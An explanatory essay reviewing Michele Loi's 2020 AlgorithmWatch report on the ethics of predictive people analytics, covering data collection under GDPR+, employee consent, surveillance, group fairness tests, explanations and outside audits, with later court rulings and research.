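# Michele Loi's AlgorithmWatch report on the ethics of people analytics

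## What the report is and how it was made

People analytics, or HR analytics, is the analysis of employee data to inform decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, training, scheduling or dismissal. In *AI in human resource management*, an International Labour Organization working paper, Berg and Johnston (2025) trace the practice to the 1980s, when personnel managers began to look for measurable links between how a firm manages its staff and how it performs. At first they searched their data for patterns in the workforce. More data and computing power have since moved the field towards prediction, and some HR departments now let software make decisions that their staff used to make.

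Michele Loi's *People Analytics must benefit the people* (2020) is a 56-page study of the ethics of people analytics' turn to prediction, which the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch published on 2 March 2020. Loi asks what the AI ethics guidelines of the preceding years imply for an employer who wants software to forecast what employees will do, or to recommend what to do about them. He is a philosopher with a doctorate in political theory, according to the biography in *Fidarsi delle macchine e fidarsi delle persone dietro alle macchine* (2024), Politecnico di Torino's announcement of a talk. In 2020 he worked at the University of Zurich's institute for biomedical ethics, and by early 2024 he had moved to AlgorithmWatch.

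AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit that does research and advocacy on automated decision-making. In December 2017 it announced that the Hans Böckler Foundation would fund a project on "Automated personnel management and co-determination" (AlgorithmWatch 2017). Co-determination in Germany gives employees' representatives a say in company decisions. The foundation works on it on behalf of the DGB, the German Trade Union Confederation, according to its *About us* page. AlgorithmWatch wanted to find out what personnel management software offers employers and employees, how much employees know about it, and what say they have in its use.

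Loi's report is the project's paper on ethics. The other papers include two legal opinions: Peter Wedde's *Automatisierung im Personalmanagement* (2020), on labour law and employee data, and one by von Lewinski (2019). They also include a guide with questions for works councils, which a German company's employees elect to represent them, and AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Positionen zum Einsatz von KI im Personalmanagement* (2020).

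### Which software it covers

Loi sorts HR software by the question it is used to answer. Descriptive analytics is used to answer "what happens?", diagnostic analytics "why did something happen?", predictive analytics "what will happen next?", and prescriptive analytics "how should one act?". He deals only with the predictive and prescriptive kinds. A tool that charts HR figures leaves the evaluation and the decision to a manager, and he does not count it as AI, though he grants that such tools also raise plenty of ethical questions. His scope therefore excludes a system that records everything an employee does but predicts nothing, however intrusive it is.

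The software Loi discusses typically profiles or scores people. Profiling assigns an employee to a group, such as "reliable" or "unreliable". Scoring does the same on a finer scale, for example by giving an employee a reliability of 0.7 out of 1. Loi's main example is a benign one. The insurer AXA has an "online career assistant" that analyses an employee's CV, builds a skill profile from it and matches that profile with vacancies inside the company. He also lists estimating how likely employees are to stay with the company, and drawing up a shop's schedule for the next day from predictions of how much each person will sell. The data can come from sources other than ordinary work records, and he mentions fitness trackers from a company health programme, wearable cameras, and badges that register social contact.

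In 2020 Loi judged that AI in HR was "still in its infancy" and that products rarely made automated decisions or even recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's position paper, published the same day, gave a different impression. It gave the growing use of software that can analyse, predict or steer performance as the reason for the whole project, and named products from Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Workday. Much of the difference arises because AlgorithmWatch included software that only analyses performance and relied on the functions that vendors advertise.

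American warehouses were already using cruder automation. *People analytics in the workplace* retells the case of Amazon, which told the US labour relations board that its production system issued warning and termination notices automatically, with "no input from supervisors". Amazon's lawyer acknowledged that the company had fired "hundreds" of people at a single site in about a year for missing productivity quotas. AlgorithmWatch thinks this would most likely be illegal in the European Union.

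The word "infancy" no longer fits what vendors sell. Berg and Johnston describe a fast-growing industry, with machine learning inside the core HR platforms of Oracle, IBM, SAP and Workday. They cite a 2023 survey by the consultancy ISG of leaders at firms with 5,000 to 50,000 workers. One organisation in three was making AI and analytics a priority in its HR and technology strategy, and fewer than half had got business value out of their investment. The survey is weak evidence of how common predictive systems are, because it covers the priorities of only large firms and doesn't count the employees who receive a score. It is also three years old. Berg and Johnston add that most of the software comes from third parties, often as an add-on to services the firm already buys. This affects everything Loi asks of employers, because they have to answer for systems they usually did not build.

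### How Loi built his framework

Loi began by interviewing five trade-union officials: Oliver Suchy, who directed the DGB's department for the digital workplace; Isabelle Schömann and Wolfgang Kowalsky of the European Trade Union Confederation; Marco Bentivogli, general secretary of the Italian metalworkers' union FIM-CISL; and Michele Carrus, who led the CGIL confederation in Sardinia. He wanted them to identify the main areas of concern, and he combined their answers with academic work on the ethics of data and algorithms, none of it specific to employment. He mentions the interviews only once in the later analysis, where he notes that the unionists saw data protection as a condition for any other guideline to apply.

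Loi took his list of values from a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena identified eleven values across 84 AI ethics guidelines: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy, beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. None appears in all 84. Loi doubts that all eleven should be called values. Transparency, for instance, is good mainly as a means to something else, such as well-being or justice, so he prefers the term "value-laden concerns".

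Loi also used the data pipeline, the sequence from collecting data, through building and testing a model, to using the model on people. He had already used it in an ethical code for data-based businesses, and had co-led the code's working group. The pipeline is useful because each stage has something to examine, first the data, then the algorithm, and then the people affected.

"Algorithm" can mean either a learning algorithm or a decision rule. A learning algorithm is the procedure that derives a decision rule from past data, and the employer then applies that rule to individual employees. With a neural network, computer scientists fully understand the learning procedure, which adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce its errors, but the resulting rule can be too complex for anyone to follow. Loi points out that when people complain that an HR system is unfair or opaque, they mean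 the decision rule.

Finally, Loi read 20 of the 84 guidelines himself to find what organisations are supposed to do, whereas Jobin and her colleagues had looked for values. He identified four types of activity: knowledge and control, transparency, accountability, and improvement.

Loi sorts by activity because guideline writers attach the same advice to different values. His example is explainability, the demand that people be able to understand what an algorithm does and why. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, puts it under transparency, Deutsche Telekom under control, the World Economic Forum under understanding, the engineers' association IEEE under accountability, and the Information Technology Industry Council under interpretability. FAT/ML, a research community on fairness in machine learning, gives it its own heading. An HR manager seeking advice on one opaque system would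 therefore have to look under six headings. Loi concludes that people use the value words as labels for practical ideas, and that their choice of label is to a significant degree arbitrary.

Loi then combined four activities, three objects and four values into a matrix of 48 cells. The values are the four standard principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), justice and autonomy. He grouped the other intrinsic values from the review under these, placing sustainability under beneficence, solidarity under justice and dignity under autonomy. He divided privacy between non-maleficence and autonomy because it concerns both security and people's control over their own information. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Josh Cowls, like the EU's expert group on AI, add explicability as a further principle. Loi instead places it with the activities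 because he considers it a precondition of transparency and accountability.

His own example takes one value, justice, and one object, the algorithm, through all four activities.

| Activity | What it asks of an organisation | The example of unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and control | Document goals, processes and outcomes | Measure how fair the algorithm is, and identify causes of unfairness that someone can change, such as the data or the mathematical objective |
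| Transparency | Communicate what it has documented | Communicate the measurement |
| Accountability | Define who is morally or legally responsible | Take legal responsibility for those processes |
| Improvement | Change processes to get better outcomes | Reduce the unfairness |

The order matters because transparency presupposes knowledge. An employer that uses a tool to rank staff for promotion, for example, cannot disclose an error rate it has never measured, though it could measure the rate and not disclose it. Accountability can fail because nobody understands the tool well enough to control it, or because somebody does but the vendor, the HR department and the data team each think controlling it is someone else's job. Improvement draws on both knowledge and control.

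Loi applies the matrix unevenly. He organises his study by object and activity, then adds the values as tags, often several at a time; accountability for data gets all four. The tags give an employer a reason to act, but little help when values conflict. Loi is also inconsistent in distinguishing between technical solutions, which a data scientist can carry out; organisational ones, which a single organisation can set up; and institutional ones, such as new laws. His example of an organisational solution is an IEEE recommendation that includes "standards and regulatory bodies", which no single company can create.

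### How much the method can support

Loi lists no employers, HR managers or software vendors among his interviewees. One of the five came from the DGB, the confederation on whose behalf the funder works. This is a reasonable choice for finding out employees' concerns, and his arguments don't depend on the interviews. The absence of employers matters more when he judges what they can afford. For example, he thinks an independent ethics process would most likely make AI in HR too expensive, but he offers no evidence from any employer.

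Only one of the 20 guidelines comes from a union body, the federation UNI Global Union. Five come from intergovernmental or supranational bodies and three from industry alliances. Deutsche Telekom is the only individual company, although by Loi's account private companies had issued most of the 84. UNI's ten principles matter more than their share suggests because they contain the demand closest to his subject, that workers get an explanation when an employer uses AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal. Most of the other documents concern AI in general, and Loi himself applies them to HR.

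Loi gives two conflicting accounts of how he chose the sample. The main text says he selected the 20 guidelines to represent different types of stakeholder, but a footnote says that, besides the EU expert group's guidelines, he took the first 19 on a website's list, skipping those he could not access or that were not in English, and that this set "turned out to be" diverse. The sample described in the footnote is a convenience sample. It is adequate for his argument about explainability, since six labels in 20 documents show inconsistent filing whatever the other 64 contain, but not for his many statements about how common a recommendation is, which use phrases like "most guidelines". He also did the reading alone and sets out no coding procedure, so a second reader might well have identified different activities.

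What guidelines recommend can also differ from what an employer ought to do, because committees can agree on a bad idea. Loi partly addresses this with his own arguments, mainly about what fairness between groups means and how transparency can backfire. These are the parts of the report that depend least on which guidelines he sampled.

Loi ends with four recommendations, though he introduces them as "three". The first three follow the pipeline, and the fourth applies across it. He says that employers should go beyond the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, when they collect data for HR analytics; developers need enough technical competence to know how their algorithms behave; organisations should carefully monitor the effect on employees; and HR and management should provide adequate transparency about the tools they use.

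## Deciding what employee data may be collected

An employer who wants to predict which employees will resign must first decide whether to collect data for that purpose. Loi thinks the GDPR could give many organisations an adequate legal standard, since it already allows for trade-offs between privacy and their other goals. But he wants employers to do more than comply with it. His ethical standard, GDPR+, also requires that employees take part in the decision and that the organisation set up internal governance to be accountable for it. The standard covers both the data used to train a system and the data about each employee the system assesses.

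Before collecting anything, the employer should answer three questions. Does it give employees the strictest privacy protection compatible with the goals of the analytics? Can it justify the purpose, and does that purpose fit its mission? Can employees take an active part in governing the system? The first question takes the goals as given, so a firm that wants to forecast resignations week by week could pass it while collecting a great deal of data. Limits on collection therefore depend mostly on the second question, and a company's own mission is a lenient standard for judging its purposes.

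Loi then recommends that an ethics board examine the purposes of the data collection. The board can be internal, with people from HR, data protection and compliance, or independent, with stakeholders who bring other perspectives. The employer should also ask employees for their opinion. Loi suggests a discussion panel, which trade-union representatives can help run, to find out which uses of data employees consider desirable and which problematic. AlgorithmWatch's German version of GDPR+ keeps the board and the call for employees' opinions but leaves out the panel and the unions.

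Loi also limits what the employer may do with the data. The employer should use it only for declared purposes, and should not cut pay or dismiss people based on a decision that is automated or that a manager merely signs off. It should share predictions with the employees they concern, so that those employees can learn from them and respond. An employer who secretly scores people on how likely they are to leave would break this rule even if all the data came from ordinary personnel files.

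### Surveillance

Loi deals with surveillance mainly through one dilemma, which is that employers may need to keep employee data to explain their decisions, but keeping it adds to the surveillance. Suppose a scheduling tool gives a shop assistant far fewer hours than her sales would suggest. If the employer has kept the readings from her badge, someone can check whether the badge failed or whether the tool counted her time in the stockroom as idle. Without the readings, the decision may be impossible to explain. But the readings also record where she was all day. Loi notes that anonymising such data may often not be feasible. In this example, it would also remove the link between the readings and the shop assistant, which is needed to explain her hours.

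Some of the guidelines Loi read recommend keeping these records. The IEEE compares them to a flight data recorder, and UNI Global Union wants an "ethical black box" in robots. The comparison is less reassuring in a workplace, because investigators open a flight recorder after an accident, while an employer can look at stored sensor data at any time and for any reason. The employer also made the decision that the employee wants to check. Loi doesn't work out a solution, but he quotes advice from the Internet Society, a non-profit, to use only the data a system needs, restrict access to them and delete them afterwards. An employer could apply this to the records themselves by keeping only the readings that fed into a decision, and only for as long as the employee can contest it.

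German courts had already limited how closely an employer may watch its staff. Wedde describes a 2017 case about "workload statistics" collected under a works agreement, which is a binding agreement between an employer and a works council. The system recorded clerks' individual work steps throughout their working hours and compared each clerk's figures with the group's over one, four and 26 weeks. The Federal Labour Court found that this put clerks under lasting pressure to keep their figures from standing out, and that the employer's interests did not justify such a serious intrusion. The system made no predictions, but a developer would want this kind of log to train a model that predicts performance.

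Wedde concludes from such cases that permanent monitoring is generally unlawful, and that covert monitoring is too unless the employer has a concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct. He considers it covert to compare time-clock records with canteen payments to catch people who misreport their hours, because employees would not expect anyone to combine the two.

### Private facts in ordinary work data

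One safeguard is to limit the types of data an employer may collect. Loi supports data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more than a purpose requires, but he points out that it fits badly with machine learning. Under a software industry guideline, developers should exclude data that are irrelevant to the prediction, but often they can learn what is relevant only by training a model on the data. If the guideline allows them to judge relevance afterwards, they have a reason to collect anything that might prove predictive. If it requires experts to judge relevance beforehand, developers give up the unexpected correlations that machine learning is supposed to find. Loi calls this second reading "very conservative", which seems an advantage when the data are about employees. It is also closer to the law as Wedde reads it, since he thinks the GDPR rules out stockpiling data beyond a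 narrowly defined purpose.

Experts can still disagree about what data is relevant. Loi gives the example of an organisation that works with migrants and worries that its employees might express xenophobic views in public. It could adopt a tool that uses employees' past social media activity to predict who is likely to do so. Some privacy laws stop employers from demanding access to social media data, but anyone can read public posts, and protecting the organisation's reputation may count as a legitimate purpose. Loi leaves open whether the organisation should adopt the tool. The tool's predictions would relate to the job, but they would put employees under suspicion for things they have not said.

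Wildhaber and Ebert (2023) take a stricter position in *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, a Swiss legal opinion that the union syndicom commissioned for a project with AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch. They would bar employers from judging applicants on data unrelated to work, even if those data correlate with job performance. That would exclude most social media activity, though the organisation in Loi's example could reply that its employees' views on migrants are related to their work.

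Loi's main objection is that even a well-drawn line between work data and private data would not protect employees. An employer legitimately holds their schedules and special requests, and a model could find a pattern in these records typical of people who are about to have a child. The employer could then use the model to guess whether an employee is about to have a child, even if she has told nobody and the employer has collected nothing sensitive. Loi says the same technique could yield guesses about sexual orientation, social class or family status. He argues that if privacy means employers have no influence over people's personal decisions, people cannot secure it by controlling which data they share.

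The guess can do harm even if it is wrong. A manager might pass over a woman for promotion because the model wrongly guessed that she was planning a child, and an employee who knows about the model might stop asking for changes to her shifts. Loi establishes that the risk exists but not how large it is, because he gives no figures on how well such a model would work in a real firm.

Anonymising the data doesn't fully prevent employers from drawing inferences about individuals. Wildhaber and Ebert point out that an employer can learn something about an employee from aggregate figures once it knows which group she belongs to. They therefore doubt that data protection law should apply only where someone can identify an individual. Such inferences make a list of permitted data types a weak safeguard. An ethics board that examines purposes, as Loi proposes, is better placed to deal with them,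 provided it also asks what else a model could reveal.

### Whether employees can freely consent

Loi writes that requiring employees' informed consent "may be appropriate, at least in some context", without saying which. He argues that employees who refuse may miss out on benefits that depend on their data, such as personalised feedback, but that the employer must spare them any avoidable disadvantage. For example, an employee who keeps her CV out of AXA's career assistant could not expect automatic matches, but she should still be able to see the vacancies and apply.

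The papers on German law in the same project are much stricter. Wedde starts from section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which lets an employer process the data it needs to hire, employ or dismiss someone, such as names and addresses. The employer needs each employee's voluntary consent to pass those details to an outside portal for booking subsidised fitness classes, because employing someone doesn't require it. AlgorithmWatch applies the same reasoning to prediction. An employer does not need to forecast an individual's behaviour to employ them, so it must obtain either voluntary consent from each person or a works agreement that permits the forecast.

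Wedde also expects most systems that predict employees' behaviour to fail a proportionality test, which weighs the intrusion against the employer's interests. He thinks only clear statutory bans would prevent inappropriate use of these systems. AlgorithmWatch presumes, without having surveyed firms, that they very often have neither consent nor a works agreement and that many are therefore breaking the law.

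Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is not free if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and under the regulation's recitals, organisations should not rely on it where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. Courts must also consider whether a contract was made conditional on consent to data processing that the contract did not require. German law also requires courts to consider the employee's dependence on the employer. Consent may still be voluntary, particularly if the employee gains a legal or economic advantage from it or both sides want the same thing.

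Employment makes this test hard to meet even when nobody makes a threat. Wedde writes that employer and employee are formally equal, but the employee is in a much weaker position, which is why labour law limits working hours and restricts dismissal. An employee who refuses consent knows that the same employer will later decide on her pay and promotion. One worker told Wildhaber and Ebert's research team that employees could opt out, but a consultant would then probably come and watch them for a whole day. Loi wants to rule out avoidable disadvantages of this kind. Subtler ones are harder to prevent, because a refusal can influence a manager's judgement for years without leaving evidence.

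Consent also has to be informed, but an employee may understand that the firm stores her shift requests and have no idea what it will later use a model to infer from them. Wildhaber and Ebert similarly point out that combining datasets can produce new findings, and that a self-learning algorithm can change fundamentally after people have agreed to it.

Wildhaber and Ebert's figures suggest that many firms do not try to get specific consent. The figures come from an online survey, aimed mainly at HR managers, in which 158 large Swiss companies took part in 2018. The researchers repeated the survey in 2020. About 60% of employers said they obtained general consent to data processing through a clause in the employment contract. A chart appears to show that 27% obtained no consent, 11% asked separately for each application, and 3% gave no answer.

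More than a third of the 158 companies used no people analytics tools, so the percentages may be based on only about a hundred firms. The percentages are also older than the legal opinion. They seem to come from a book chapter by Wildhaber and Gabriel Kasper, dated 2020 in the University of St. Gallen's list of the research project's publications, *Publikationsverzeichnis SNF NFP 75*.

A new employee signs a blanket consent clause with the rest of the contract, possibly years before the employer buys the software. Swiss law is fairly lenient about this. According to Wildhaber and Ebert, it permits pre-ticked boxes and does not strictly ban making a contract conditional on unrelated consent. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and a blanket clause probably wouldn't either. Wildhaber and Ebert also report that only 53% of employees understood what their employer analysed.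 The survey was aimed at HR managers, so this figure is presumably the managers' own estimate.

### Panels, works agreements and the courts

Loi's employee panel would solve part of this problem. Its members could object on everyone's behalf, so that no employee had to stand out by refusing, and union representatives would depend less on the employer's goodwill than employees do. But the employer would still decide what to do with the panel's advice, because Loi gives the panel no veto and says only that the employer should not ignore employees' views. UNI Global Union goes further in one of the guidelines Loi read, demanding that workers have a right to "access, manage and control" the data that AI systems generate. Loi quotes this demand but does not include it in GDPR+.

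Experience in Switzerland gives some reason to doubt that an employee panel would have much influence. Wildhaber and Ebert describe case studies of five large companies. During pilot projects, some of these companies appointed employees as "power users" to explain the new system and collect complaints. It was often unclear how much this feedback influenced the final system. These arrangements were informal, and a panel with union support might do better. In the 2018 survey, however, only 10.5% of firms said they involved unions in designing or using people analytics tools, while almost 60% said they involved consultants.

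Unlike a panel's advice, a works agreement requires the consent of both the employer and the works council. AlgorithmWatch notes that neither side can force the other into an agreement that permits prediction. This weakens a council that wants rules, but it also lets the council refuse to sign, in which case the employer must find another legal basis.

In March 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-34/21 on a dispute over live-streamed lessons in the German state of Hesse, where the authorities had not asked teachers for their consent. The court held that a national rule on employee data must add something to the GDPR and contain specific safeguards for employees. If the rule merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions, national courts must normally disregard it. The Hessian rule closely resembled the part of section 26 on which Wedde had relied, so the ruling put that provision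 in serious doubt too.

Employers must now look to the GDPR itself, which also lets private companies process data for a "legitimate interest" if employees' rights do not outweigh it. AlgorithmWatch's two options, consent or a works agreement, therefore seem less exhaustive than they did in 2020. An employer who relied on legitimate interest to predict behaviour would still have to pass the balancing test, which Wedde expected most such systems to fail.

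In December 2024 the court ruled on works agreements in case C-65/23. A German company had sent employee data to its American parent to test Workday's HR platform, and had transferred more than its works agreement allowed. The court held that a works agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including that the processing is necessary, and that judges must be free to review this in full. A works council therefore cannot make an otherwise unlawful system lawful by signing an agreement. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded 200 euros to the employee who had sued, for the loss of control over his data. That amount is unlikely to deter a large employer.

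In 2020 AlgorithmWatch called on the German government to pass the employee data law it had long been considering. The labour and interior ministries produced a draft in October 2024, with rules on profiling and on when an employee's consent counts as voluntary. The governing coalition collapsed the following month, and the draft never reached parliament.

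## Testing whether the algorithm is fair and can be explained

A decision rule can be unfair even if employees freely agreed to share their data. Loi imagines a multinational that advertises programming jobs to its own staff. It wants to show the advert only to people who are likely to be interested, so that nobody else has to read it, and employees have let it use their browsing history for this one purpose. The resulting model gives a higher score to visitors to Stack Exchange, a site popular with programmers, and a lower score to visitors to Pinterest. Most of the Pinterest visitors in the training data were women, and very few of those women were programmers. The model does not use gender as an input, but 95% of the employees who see the advert are men. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion has different results for different groups.

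### Three fairness tests for one job advert

An invented example shows why people can disagree about whether such a tool is fair. Suppose the firm employs 100 men, 40 of whom are interested in the job, and 100 women, 10 of whom are interested. The tool shows the advert to 40 men, 32 of them interested, and to 5 women, 4 of them interested.

Predictive parity requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in each group. The tool passes, because 80% of the men and 80% of the women who see the advert are interested. Equalized odds requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The tool fails this test, because an interested man has an 80% chance of seeing the advert and an interested woman has a 40% chance. The firm could fix this by showing the advert to 20 women, 8 of them interested, but then only 40% of the women who see it would be interested. Demographic parity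 requires equal selection rates, so 40 women would have to see the advert, and at least 30 of them would be uninterested.

| | Men | Women, predictive parity | Women, equalized odds | Women, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the advert | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Interested people who see it | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | At most 10 of 10 |
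| Uninterested people who see it | 8 of 60 (13%) | 1 of 90 (1%) | 12 of 90 (13%) | At least 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Share of viewers who are interested | 80% | 80% | 40% | At most 25% |

Predictive parity and equalized odds conflict arithmetically. Let *b* be the share of a group that is interested, *t* the share of interested people who see the advert, and *f* the share of uninterested people who see it. The share of viewers who are interested is then *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Equalized odds makes *t* and *f* the same for men and women, but *b* is 40% for men and 10% for women, so the share of viewers who are interested differs between them, which violates predictive parity. Loi notes that a tool can pass both tests only if the two groups are equally interested or its predictions are perfect.

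He gives an argument for each test. Under equalized odds, the firm can hide the advert from people who can't program or don't want to. That seems fair enough, as long as interested people have an equal chance of seeing it, but it may reproduce the status quo. Under demographic parity, more women would find out how many good programming jobs there are, and some might learn to code or make sure that their daughters can. Predictive parity suits an employer who values every employee's contribution equally, because a positive prediction is then equally reliable whoever it is about.

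Predictive parity is also easier to check than equalized odds. The firm can check predictive parity by counting clicks among the people who saw the advert, but for equalized odds it must also find out how many interested people never saw it. A vendor may therefore report only predictive parity because it could not measure equalized odds.

The harm an error does also matters. Thirty women who skip an irrelevant advert lose a few seconds each, but in Loi's second case a mistake could deprive someone of a job or endanger children. An employer screens applicants to drive a school bus and wants to exclude anyone likely to drive drunk. The best predictor is whether a person has visited alcohol-related websites. Even if it is equally reliable for Christians and Muslims, and so satisfies predictive parity, the employer will wrongly exclude a larger share of sober Christians than of sober Muslims,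 because more Christians visit such sites.

Loi concludes that the choice between the tests is moral, not technical, and that experts in statistics or machine learning have no special authority over it. One moral question is whether people who would do equally well should get equal chances even if their groups differ on average. Another is whether an employer may judge someone on information that shows only how similar she is to other people.

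Loi's explanation contains two slips. He once calls predictive parity "the equalizing of specificity", but specificity is the share of actual negatives that a tool classifies correctly. In the invented example, that is the share of uninterested people who don't see the advert, which is 87% for men and 99% for women even though predictive parity holds. In a footnote on the bus drivers, he also compares one million wrongly excluded Christians with one wrongly excluded Muslim, although equalized odds concerns rates, and a large group can have more errors than a small one at the same error rate. His conclusion still holds because his figures imply two groups of equal size, so the rates are as unequal as the counts.

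### How Loi's later papers choose between the tests

Loi wrote in 2020 that the debate about how to choose a test was only beginning, and he has since co-written several papers on it. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine demographic parity, also called statistical parity. A natural view is that an employer should enforce it if all groups are born with the same potential but look different because of injustice or faulty measurement. For example, applicants from a poorer group may have weaker CVs because they had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships.

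They reject this view with two counterexamples. In the first, injustice forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies would be born with a severe disease. A perfectly accurate test shows which pregnancies need a treatment that has side effects. Treating both groups at the same rate would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one, and nobody would gain. In the second, rescue drones save more lives in a dense city than in its suburbs, so an efficient system gives city dwellers ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice put the two groups where they live, yet fairness seems to call for more equal chances. They concede that the second case is less conclusive. The two cases suggest that an employer should ask who gains and who loses from a prediction, as well as why the groups differ.

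Employers in the United States often face a version of demographic parity anyway. Under a rule of thumb from 1978, a firm may be liable for indirect discrimination if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of another group's rate. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring tools treat this rule as a hard limit. If the rule applied to the invented advert, the firm would have to show the advert to 32 women instead of 5.

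*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) discusses calibration between groups, which is closely related to predictive parity. Calibration between groups means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The advert tool meets this condition for positive predictions but not for negative ones. Among the people who don't see the advert, 13% of the men and 6% of the women are interested.

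Loi and Heitz argue that calibration matters in some cases and not in others. In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender, and each watches a film if its score suggests a better than even chance of enjoying it. Watching a good film is worth +1 to them, watching a bad one −1 and not watching 0, so watching a film they have probability *p* of enjoying is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. Ann's scores are calibrated, meaning they match the true probabilities, but Bob's aren't, so he makes worse choices. If the system gives all men miscalibrated scores like Bob's, it discriminates against men. Equal error rates would not necessarily help, because some mistakes are worse than others. Watching a film with a 10% chance of pleasing you loses 0.8 on average, but only 0.2 if the chance is 40%.

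Their other case is a judge who decides on parole. Here the harm falls on the prisoners, and Loi and Heitz count only the detention of people who would not have reoffended. If that happens at the same rate to men and women who would not reoffend, neither group is worse off than the other, even if the risk labels are not calibrated. They acknowledge that equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm if one averages the harm over all prisoners, including those who would reoffend.

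This applies fairly directly to HR. An employee who uses AXA's career assistant to decide where to apply resembles Ann or Bob, so the assistant's scores should mean the same thing for everyone. When a manager uses scores to decide whom to promote, the employees bear the consequences of errors, so error rates may matter more. Loi and Heitz only suggest this distinction. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) goes further and rejects the widespread claim that calibration has a special moral status because it gives scores the same meaning across groups.

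Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024) set out a more general principle in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. It requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of their group. Their poster, *Fair equality of chances*, shows how different tests follow from it. If interest in the job justifies seeing the advert, and seeing it is the benefit, the principle amounts to equalized odds. If one instead compares people who received the same decision and treats the predicted outcome as the benefit, it amounts to predictive parity. If nothing justifies showing the advert to some people and not others, everyone should have the same chance of seeing it, which is demographic parity. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, turned the principle into a step-by-step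 procedure for choosing a test.

The principle shows what the moral choice is about, but the employer still has to make it. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi also argue that tests of this kind, which compare groups, do not equalize the chances of actual individuals. Under equalized odds, 8 of the 10 interested women see the advert. The other two may never have had a chance of seeing it, because they learned to code from books and their browsing history doesn't show it.

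### Explaining the system and explaining a decision

An employee who is passed over for promotion will probably care more about why than about group error rates. Loi separates explaining a whole system from explaining one of its decisions. To explain the system, developers document where the data came from, how they cleaned it, which features the model uses, how they tested it and what mathematical goal they gave it. They can do this even if the decision rule is too complex for anyone to follow, so Loi rejects the "mystique" that designers inevitably lose control of neural networks.

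A post-hoc explanation gives the main factors behind a single decision. Employees need such explanations, and so do HR managers, who might reasonably think it irresponsible to promote someone on a recommendation they don't understand. An input-influence explanation lists the factors and shows whether each helped or hurt and how much weight it had. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. Loi's example is an employee who would have got the position with better English and at least three more years in her present role.

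Explanations that list the main factors in a decision can mislead, and so can counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. If ten factors have roughly equal weight and the explanation lists only four for simplicity, the employee will think those four decided the matter, when together they account for about 40% of the result. A counterfactual may involve changes she can't make, such as to her past salary or her choice of degree. If the developer allows only feasible suggestions, she may not want to follow any of them. An employer can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to understand directly, but Loi says such models are often less accurate.

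### Do explanations make decisions seem fairer?

Loi admits that the benefits of explanations depend on "speculative psychological hypotheses" about how people respond to them. His main evidence is an experiment reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). The researchers invented cases in which a computer had denied someone something, such as a loan or a promotion, and asked people in the UK how just the decision was. They tested four styles of explanation: input influence, a "sensitivity" style much like a counterfactual, a comparison with a similar past case, and statistics about the person's demographic group.

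In the laboratory, 19 participants talked through their reactions. One responded sarcastically to an automatic rejection for promotion: "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" The researchers then divided 325 people online into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The style mostly made no significant difference. It did matter in a further study, where 65 people compared all four styles for the same decision. The comparison with a past case did worst, particularly against the sensitivity style. But this study covered only loans and car insurance.

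Loi writes that the experiment showed explanations generally make decisions seem more just. That goes beyond the results, since Binns and colleagues report no comparison between people who got an explanation and people who got none. Participants who said they understood a decision process did tend to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40. Understanding may make people more accepting, or people may be readier to say they understand a process they approve of. The cases were also hypothetical, so participants had no real promotion at stake.

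*How People Analytics can affect the perception of fairness in the workplace* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes an experiment more directly linked to work. Participants played employees and moved sliders on a screen to the right position, which made their performance easy to measure. A manager then set their bonus with or without access to people analytics, or left the decision to an autonomous system. The researchers deliberately gave some of the best performers a very low bonus.

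These participants thought the low bonus even more unfair if analytics had played any part, including when it only informed the manager. They felt betrayed by the manager, demanded more compensation and were more likely to want to retaliate. HIIG's account omits the sample size and effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. The study also didn't test whether an explanation would have helped. Still, it suggests that keeping a human in charge doesn't protect an employer from resentment, and that explanations may have to overcome initial distrust.

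Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for the group tests, because a bad explanation can still make people feel better. If the tool is biased, employees would be better off angry about it than reassured by the employer's description.

### Why Loi wants outside watchdogs

Few HR managers can check a model themselves. Loi, drawing on earlier work with Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò, distinguishes two ways they might rely on it. Simple trust means using a technology with little knowledge of how it works and little control over it. This is rational if the technology benefits the average user who uses it as intended. Reflective trust means relying on a technology because a trustworthy assessment has led one to believe it is worth relying on.

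Loi thinks simple trust is not enough for HR software, because competition doesn't reliably remove bad products from the market. A manager may use a poor tool for years without noticing, since she rarely finds out how well the rejected candidates would have done. Loi therefore wants auditors, certifiers, NGOs and investigative journalists to examine these tools. Developers would give them the detailed documentation that most employees couldn't use. He also advises employers to seek outside validation of their methods and, if possible, to let researchers audit their algorithms with anonymised data.

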